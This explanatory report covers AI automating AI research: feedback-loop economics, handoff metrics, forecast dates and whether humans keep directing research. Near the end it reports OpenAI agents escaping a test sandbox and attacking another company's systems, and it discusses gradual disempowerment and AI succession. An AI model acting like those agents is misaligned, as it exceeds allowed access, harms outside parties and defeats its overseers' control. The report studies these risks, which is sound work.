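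Anthropic's October polls suggest this is possible but don't establish it. Staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling exceeds 15 per cent per point only if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher and the staff's guesses fairly measure research effort. METR's criticism of the polls gives little reason to believe they do.

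The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of how fast software efficiency grows differ widely. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed, including that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

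All four growth rates come from studies the economists list, though the two lower ones cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. With the 10-fold estimate, an effect of 9 per cent would be enough. But if efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better software raises capability less when compute is fixed, and the loop is weaker than the table suggests.

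On the economists' preferred figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but plausible changes to those figures could reverse that conclusion. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and think nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Which data would show the handoff happening?

The economists say the three most important unknowns are how fast software efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how the laboratories divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

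The share of advances made by AI is the most direct measure of the handoff. A laboratory could list the changes that made its latest model better than the one before, estimate how much each contributed, and record whether a person or an AI system proposed, built and tested it. This would avoid the main fault of counting code or projects, because an idea that halved the cost of training would count for more than a thousand small repairs. It would still be hard to divide the credit for joint work, such as when an AI system proposes fifty ideas and a researcher picks the one that succeeds.

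An experiment can separate what people contribute to research from what AI contributes. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including a randomised comparison of people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams on a wide range of real projects, people would no longer be adding much. The handoff would be incomplete if the mixed teams stayed well ahead, however much of the code AI wrote. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and the results depend on which people and tasks the organisers choose. Most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing ideas.

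Spending figures are easier to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking compute as a share of all research spending, because the share should rise as AI replaces paid staff. According to Rai, the value of Claude use inside Anthropic passed monthly personnel costs in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. But Anthropic valued this use at the prices its customers pay, which may be far above its own costs, and left employees' stock out of the personnel costs. Compute spending can also rise because experiments get larger. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want laboratories to report spending on AI researchers separately from spending on experiments. They found no public data on spending on AI researchers.

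Staff numbers are another possible sign of a handoff, which Chan and colleagues expect to reduce the number of researchers a company needs. Anthropic's total headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, although the share of junior people in its technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 per cent. A company that no longer needed people for research probably wouldn't hire so many, unless they did other work. But staff numbers can grow even while part of the job is rapidly automated, as the case of radiologists suggests.

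How researchers spend their time could reveal the change earlier. If they spent less of the day on experiments and more on checking what agents had done, the work would be passing to AI even while the staff grew. Anthropic's data suggest such a shift, with setting up, directing and supervising AI rising from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this with tracking software, though employees may object. They also want companies to list which actions AI may take without a person's approval, which bears on who controls the research as well as who does it.

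No company has set a level on any of these measures at which it would slow down or add safeguards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publish automation figures without such thresholds. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly.

The most useful evidence about self-sustaining acceleration would be progress at a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing. Laboratories are unlikely to stop buying chips just to measure this, but they could vary labour and compute on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each and comparing how much they achieve, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. A laboratory could also ask its managers, at even lower cost, how much more progress they would make with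 twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

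## When might the handoff come, and how are the dates worked out?

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to move their dates forward by years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that an AI system able to replace an AI company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Yet a panel of experts that answered a survey that spring gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals at desk jobs. (A median date is one that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.)

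Part of the gap exists because the two groups were forecasting different events.

### What the dates refer to

Forecasts usually concern one of four events:

- An automated coder can do all of a company's programming. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for AI research as a whole. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
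- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.
- Faster growth in the world economy also depends on factories, power stations and firms' willingness to change.

The second event is close to a handoff within AI research, but its test compares AI alone with people alone. A company whose AI passed the test might still do better using AI and people together, so it would have a reason to keep its researchers.

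*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the handoff is complete when AI agents develop their successors without any human direction, work, review or authorisation. The paper reports that leading AI companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028, although people at those companies still set the broad direction and approve major launches.

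Surveys mostly ask about AI in general. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting website Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass tests that include an exam and a video game. Another question also requires the AI to assemble a complicated model car. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be automated.

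The table also includes a date for the automated coder and a view from the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The date comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), as reported in the Japanese trade press by 一色 (2026) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

| Event | Forecast | Median or odds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | May 2031 | Now out of date |
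| AI completes AI research projects that take people months | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | Mid-2028 | The trend since 2024 continues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Superhuman AI researcher | *Quickly, There’s No Time*, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | |
| Nobody left in AI research, even to make decisions | AI companies, according to Pistillo and colleagues | 2027–2028 | |
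| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | |
| General AI, including the model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | |
| AI beats strong professionals at all desk jobs | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |
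| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Every occupation could be automated | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |
| American growth near 10 per cent a year | Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | About 2040 | Machines improve as fast as computers have |

The early dates mostly concern AI research, the field where a handoff is likely to come first.

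### Extending the trend in task length

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and 18 others, bases its mid-2028 date on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take people several months. The paper calls such extrapolations tentative.

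The method needs only a starting point, a doubling time and a target. Suppose that in September 2026 AI could do tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. A three-month project, which takes about 500 hours, would then be five doublings away, and a one-year project of about 2,000 hours would be seven.

| Doubling time | Three-month projects | One-year projects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | December 2027 | June 2028 |
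| 4 months | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| 7 months | August 2029 | October 2030 |

Even the slowest trend gives a date within about four years, so the choice of trend matters less than whether the tests measure the right thing. A system that finishes half of its three-month projects wastes a lot of time on the others, and someone has to work out which ones succeeded. Average scores also hide specific weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 Astra still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days.

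*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that these extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, which favours tidy problems. According to the essay, internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI succeeding only at much shorter tasks. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

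This is better evidence about everyday research than a benchmark, but it could be biased in the other direction. If staff don't give AI month-long projects because they expect it to fail, usage records will contain few long successes. The essay also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose speed-up changed the November forecasts.

### From a faster Anthropic to a date in 2027

Starting from METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent, even with the most aggressive version of their model. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

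| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its ability to judge which ideas are worth trying | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much more productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
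| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming the software loop is strong enough to accelerate | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

One simple way to estimate a date is to extend the trend in the automation figures. Claude led 1 per cent of Anthropic's research in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, a gain of five percentage points a month. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100 per cent in November 2027. But people still supervise the work Claude leads, so they would have some work left to hand over even at 100 per cent.

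In the last method in the table, the full model produces many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI affects research. Lifland and colleagues keep only the futures in which AI has sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026, then take the median date. When they also require the effect to have been only 1.2 times in May, the dates move later, because the remaining futures have slower growth than those selected by the first filter alone.

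The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same few months of data from one company. The filter also assumes that the 1.7 is right. METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 times the old one at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2 (1.3/1.06) to 2.1 (3/1.4).

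The model gave this observation a less than 4 per cent chance, which could also mean that the model is wrong. If so, its fastest futures aren't a safe guide either. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible errors in the model but reach no strong conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more compute for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had largely ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training and experiments are separate uses of chips. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration than the 1.7 figure implies, and the filter keeps futures in which progress is too fast.

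### How long the transition could take

In 2023 Davidson published a model of the time between partial and full automation, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes as an early formal model of how AI might take off. Davidson's model compares the compute needed to train AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks with the compute needed for 100 per cent. It then simulates how quickly developers would close the gap as they spent more, bought better chips and found better algorithms. In the simulation, AI speeds up all of this as it takes over more tasks.

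Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If AI's help raises the growth to a hundredfold a year after two years, the transition takes three. Davidson's median was about three years. Today's forecasters have data from inside AI companies that he lacked. Those data cover AI research, whereas his 20 per cent referred to cognitive work across the economy.

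The AI Futures Project has greatly shortened its estimates of the later part of the transition. Its December 2025 model put superintelligence in July 2034, just over three years after the automated coder. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at nearly everything would arrive by the end of that year.

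Tadepalli considers this second step the weakest part of the forecast. METR's measurements of how AI affects AI research are evidence about when that research will be automated, but they don't establish that automated researchers could quickly learn medicine or law. People who expect a long transition usually think the hard part is collecting data from outside AI research, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

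*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how much progress could accelerate after full automation. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Using all of that compute for research would also leave none for customers.

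The same paper then calculates the acceleration from the idea production function, using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. Software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at first. The growth rate rises as A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, and a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

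The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as on the ratio λ/β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if some of them duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75 and the ratio unchanged, the same calculation gives about 30 months. For two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range for the ratio includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

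### Expert panels and the decades between forecasts

The median panellist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts' date of 2050 is the median if that happens, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent somewhat later. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047 on the same condition. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's visit to Anthropic, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

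The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers surveyed put the date for all occupations 69 years after the date for all tasks. Their date for all tasks also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These answers probably don't reflect a settled view of how AI will develop.

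Even people who agreed on the event and the wording could give dates decades apart if they disagreed about whether feedback compounds. Suppose the remaining work would take 20 years at today's pace. If the pace doubles after every five years' worth of progress, the work takes 5 + 2½ + 1¼ + ⅝ years, or about 9.4. With the same feedback, 40 years of work would take about 10 years. So if one forecaster thinks 20 years of work remain and another thinks 40, their dates would be 20 years apart if both expect no feedback, but only about seven months apart if both expect feedback like this.

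So to change a believer's date much, a sceptic has to argue that the feedback will weaken before the work is finished, for example because experiments need more compute or because some skills need data from the physical world. Arguing that the problem is twice as hard won't change the date much.

### A date that depends on luck

The equations for an intelligence explosion reach infinity on a single date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replace steady progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software efficiency by a fixed factor and shortens the expected wait for the next one. As with radioactive decay, the chance that the next improvement arrives tomorrow doesn't depend on how long researchers have waited.

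In this model, whether an explosion happens depends only on whether λ is greater than β, not on chance. But chance greatly affects the date, especially if progress comes in big steps. The table uses the formulas from Li and colleagues with the same λ, β and starting pace as the 17-month calculation.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 16.8 months | 1.6 months |
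| Doubling | 19 months | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 16 months |

With many small improvements, short and long waits mostly cancel out. With doublings, the middle 90 per cent of outcomes range from about 10 to 32 months. A late explosion usually happens because the first improvement took a long time.

The uncertainty in the forecast shrinks only in proportion to the time left before the explosion. When 19 months remain on average, the standard deviation is 7 months, and when 1.9 months remain, it is 0.7 months. A government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time would have to start while the expected wait for a doubling was at least 5.6 months, if each improvement is a doubling. In this example, the wait is 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, so the government would have to start before full automation.

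These figures assume that λ and β are known exactly. If λ might be only slightly greater than β, the explosion could take almost any length of time. The smooth-growth version reaches infinity after about 17 months if λ exceeds β by 0.39, after 14 years if the gap is 0.039, and after 139 years if it is 0.0039. Li and colleagues show that if λ could be arbitrarily close to β, the average waiting time can be infinite even though an explosion is certain. A forecaster should then give the median, because an infinite average is useless as a forecast.

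Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. Their observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and knows how large the acceleration would be if there were one. The number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

(12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is about 1.64 if the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, and equals (λ − β) times the natural logarithm of the factor by which an improvement multiplies efficiency. For doublings, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.69, or 0.27, so the observer needs about eight of them. On average, eight doublings take nearly 17 of the 19 months. If each improvement raises efficiency by only 5 per cent, the observer needs about 45 improvements, which take a little under 10 of the 17 months.

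(The formula is most accurate when ℓ is small, so the eight is a rough figure.)

Real observers would need longer, because nobody can count improvements so neatly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, in 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. People could reasonably count the release as 722 new ideas, 372 or far fewer, and the count may change as the proofs are checked. Li and colleagues say that their numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts of AI development.

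### How earlier dates have fared

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the date, and it gave him no way to calculate it.

In 1993, Vinge expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but 2023 passed without a machine that was better than people at everything. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended yet.

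Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check because he attached numbers to them. In 2001 he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second, by about 2023. Graphics cards at around that price fell short by a factor of tens to hundreds, depending on the precision of the calculations. AI still made enormous progress, which suggests that matching the brain's raw speed was a poor way to predict when useful AI would arrive. His best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, have yet to be tested.

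The record is biased against forecasters in one respect. Until the handoff happens, a forecast can be shown to be too early, but not correct or too late. Someone who predicted in 1965 that the handoff would come in 2300 could turn out to be far more wrong than Good.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. When it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) explains that he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of possible futures. In December 2025 the group pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years. 一色 attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, but the AI Futures Project said that a large part of it came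 from expecting AI to speed up research less before full automation. METR's report contradicted that assumption eleven months later, and the dates moved earlier.

*Quickly, There's No Time* criticises forecasters for shifting their dates so far in response to one report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing similar claims for months. It also notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date, so some shifts are unavoidable.

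Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning roughly a system smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making predictions, restates this one so that it can be proved wrong, and concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

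## If AI does the research, do people still decide where it goes?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have tried since 1859 to prove this hypothesis, which is that certain points of a function all lie on a single line. The model didn't prove it, but it proved that more than 66 per cent of the points lie on the line, where the best earlier result was about 42 per cent. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how the model came up with more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and a computer checked every step.

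The employee set an aim for work that they could not have done themselves, as funders often do. A charity's trustees can pay for cancer research without being able to run an experiment, because they can hire people to judge the work and can stop paying if it isn't good. So AI could do all of the research while people still directed it, provided that they could still judge the work and stop it.

### Five decisions

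A research programme involves at least five kinds of decision. People need to know something different to keep each one.

| Decision | What people need to know | How it could pass to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | What they want, and roughly what is possible | People adopt whatever aims AI suggests |
| Choosing problems | Which problems matter for the aim, and which are within reach | People name a field and agents pick the problems |
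| Approving resources | What a project might achieve, and what else the money could buy | AI draws up the shortlist |
| Judging results | Whether a result is correct, new and useful | People accept AI reviews that they can't assess |
| Deployment | What harm a result could do, and whether anyone could undo it | Competitors use results at once, so nobody waits |

Setting aims takes the least technical knowledge, since patients can want a cure without knowing any biology. Judging results usually takes the most, and it also affects the other decisions, because nobody can sensibly choose the next problem without knowing what the last project found.

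Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, let swarms of AI agents choose their own research problems. They gave the agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. They point out that at a larger scale, whoever chooses the problems sets the agenda for a field.

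OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that in September people at the company still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. As evidence, OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it.

That is weak evidence about who decides, because planning takes few words. A one-page plan can determine what agents build with their next million lines of code. Agents can also influence a plan that people write, because their analysis of the last experiment affects which next step looks promising. Better evidence would be how often OpenAI's managers reject an agent's recommendations, and whether the managers turn out to be right.

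### Moving up to the board

The writer Jason Crawford expects AI to give people more control over what happens. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he describes people moving up a level each time AI masters a job. A researcher becomes the head of a laboratory of virtual scientists. If AI can run the laboratory too, the researcher can become a chief executive. If AI can also do that job, people can still act as a board of directors, which sets goals and evaluates whether managers have met them.

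On this view, the power to direct research could also spread. Today a family affected by a rare disease has to persuade a company or a public funder to study it. If AI researchers were cheap, the family could commission the work, and the Riemann result suggests that they might not need scientific training to do so. (They would still need a laboratory for the experiments.)

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that no chess player can follow the reasoning of the best chess programs, but people still decide what to use the programs for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, for example, can't fly the plane but can choose where to go.

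Crawford doesn't think this will happen automatically. Board members would have to question AI advice, check facts for themselves, order audits and replace systems that perform badly. He warns that AI tends to do the work for people instead of with them, and cites students who learned less when they used ChatGPT for homework without guidance.

The members of a real board can usually understand a rival candidate's criticisms of the chief executive, and can appoint that candidate instead. Crawford's human board might lack this advantage. If all the candidates were versions of one AI model, dismissing the chief executive would change little. Crawford sees this danger and wants several different models in use.

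### More results than people can check

In September 2026 about ten thousand OpenAI agents spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and another 17 hours turning it into a form a computer could check. Weeks later, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. The computer can confirm that each step follows from the one before, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what OpenAI says it means.

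*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers produce k times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper gets about 1/k of the attention. Suppose a funding committee used to spend four hours on each of ten proposals. With a thousand proposals, it would have less than two and a half minutes for each. If AI picked the best ten, the committee could still spend four hours on each, but AI would have rejected the other 99 per cent before anyone on the committee saw them.

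The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Better AI can help with the checking, but it can also lead researchers into fields they don't know and produce more material for them to assess.

So far, checking reduces the gains from AI without cancelling them. In a survey of 637 British and American scientists, 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, which could still leave them well ahead. Journals are under more strain. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures showing that their review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024.

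In Achim's theoretical model, making research easier could even reduce the amount of verified knowledge. Ambitious projects used to take so much effort that weaker researchers rarely attempted them, so editors could treat ambition as a sign of quality. AI makes ambitious-looking papers easy to produce. Editors can demand still broader work to tell researchers apart, but broader work takes longer to review. Past some point, editors do better to stop trying to tell researchers apart, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so this makes them volunteer less. The loss disappears if editors can observe quality directly, which makes better ways of screening papers especially valuable.

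People could also use results without checking them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this is the likely outcome, because the cost of automated work is falling while the cost of expert checking is rising. Waiting for experts slows a company down immediately, whereas the harm from an unchecked result may come much later or fall on someone else.

People can audit AI research without reading all of it. If 1 per cent of results are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error, whether the agents produced ten thousand results or ten million. Gusev and Bernal Neira want audits of this kind, with published error rates. Sampling is much less effective at catching rare disasters. If one result in a million is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 0.03 per cent chance of including a dangerous one.

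A correct result can still be dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery system that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known nerve agents. Reviewers who check only whether results are correct and new would pass them, so somebody has to ask separately whether to produce or release them.

AI could do much of the checking. Crawford imagines AI systems testing each other's code, simulating each other's designs and verifying every reference in every published paper. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that AI has already found subtle flaws in advanced proofs when researchers made it check its own work rigorously. But *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds AI less reliable at verifying research than at producing it, and notes that automated reviews can read well but miss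 decisive flaws.

Another AI reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the others. Two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same errors. Models trained on similar data tend to share errors, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want each field to keep training people who understand it well enough to notice them.

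### When institutions stop needing people

An airline passenger arrives safely partly because the pilot wants to arrive too and the airline needs passengers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of society works this way, and that AI could weaken the arrangement without any AI system rebelling.

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on them for labour, taxes and cooperation.
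2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
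5. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and unable to reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues cite states that rely on oil revenue as a partial precedent. Governments that don't need taxes from their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. Even those governments need people to staff their police and armies, but AI could reduce that need too, making governments less responsive still.

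Kulveit and colleagues mention that a similar argument would apply to research, but don't develop it. Scientists now influence research because nobody can do it without them. They can refuse to work on a weapon, warn the public about a danger or leave for a rival. Governments that want new technology also have to educate people to create it. If AI did the research, a government or company could pursue aims that most scientists reject, and would have less reason to train new scientists. Crawford suggests letting AI agents report unethical tasks, which would replace part of the check scientists provide, but whoever controls the agents might be able to disable the reporting.

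*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that everyone loses power. If AI systems earn no wages, their owners receive the income from their work, and governments could tax any wages the systems did earn. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The author instead expects power to become concentrated in a few people, and guesses that, if AI does what its owners want, disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration.

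For most people, the difference might not matter much. Research directed by a few dozen owners is still under human direction, but a patient with a rare disease would have no more say than if AI chose the projects. Owners' formal rights don't guarantee them real power either. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. (Kings didn't lose that power quietly, however. Parliament fought a civil war and executed one of them.)

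People could also use politics to keep control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this protection is conditional. In its formal model, institutions protect people only while what AI would lose without people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10 units, and AI would lose 8 without them and 4 in a conflict. The total loss is 12, so institutions protect people. If AI would lose only 3 without people, the total falls to 7 and institutions no longer protect them.

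In this model, AI is a party with its own interests, while the optimistic replies assume that AI does what its owners want. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company's live systems. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". People had lost control of particular actions but could still intervene, and OpenAI responded by shutting down part of its training infrastructure and restoring it with new restrictions.

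Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict, because they include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it, as if people would not react. Mathematicians have already reacted. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies were harming the subject by using its problems as benchmarks. OpenAI then set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on communicating results. That gave mathematicians some influence over how OpenAI releases its work, but not over which problems it attempts.

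Delegating research decisions to AI matters less than losing the ability to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a laboratory that lets AI choose its experiments for a year has given up very little. A country that has trained no biologists for thirty years has given up much more, because it would need many years to train people who can judge the work.

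### AI as humanity's successor

Some writers would accept AI permanently taking over the direction of progress. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture and eventually outgrow it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that such a succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting.

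One objection is that inevitability doesn't make an outcome good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. The comparison with children is also doubtful. Parents can accept their children making different choices because they expect the children to share some basic concerns, such as affection and a dislike of suffering. AI systems might share these concerns, but greater intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

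It also matters whether the successors would be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological wonders with nobody in it to enjoy them. If AI systems have no experiences, a civilisation made up only of them could keep making discoveries that benefit no one. If they do have experiences, their welfare would matter, but that alone wouldn't justify displacing the people already here, who have not agreed to it.

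People could hand decisions to AI without accepting it as a successor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to AI that shared their interests could be a grave mistake. If they did hand it over, they would still receive the benefits. But the piece also describes how belief in AI succession might spread for bad reasons. People who profited from giving AI more control might persuade themselves that whatever it wanted was worthwhile, even filling the world with paperclips.

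### Would it still be human progress?

"Human progress" can mean progress that people make, choose or benefit from. If an AI system discovered a malaria vaccine without anyone asking for it, few people would deny that humanity had progressed, although the discovery would not be a human achievement.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a case that is harder to call human progress. The economy grows rapidly and people are no poorer than today, but almost all activity goes into building computers and performing calculations that serve no human purpose. Technology would advance, and growth in gross world product might accelerate spectacularly. But people would not have chosen the advance or gained from it, so it would be human progress only in the sense that their ancestors started it.

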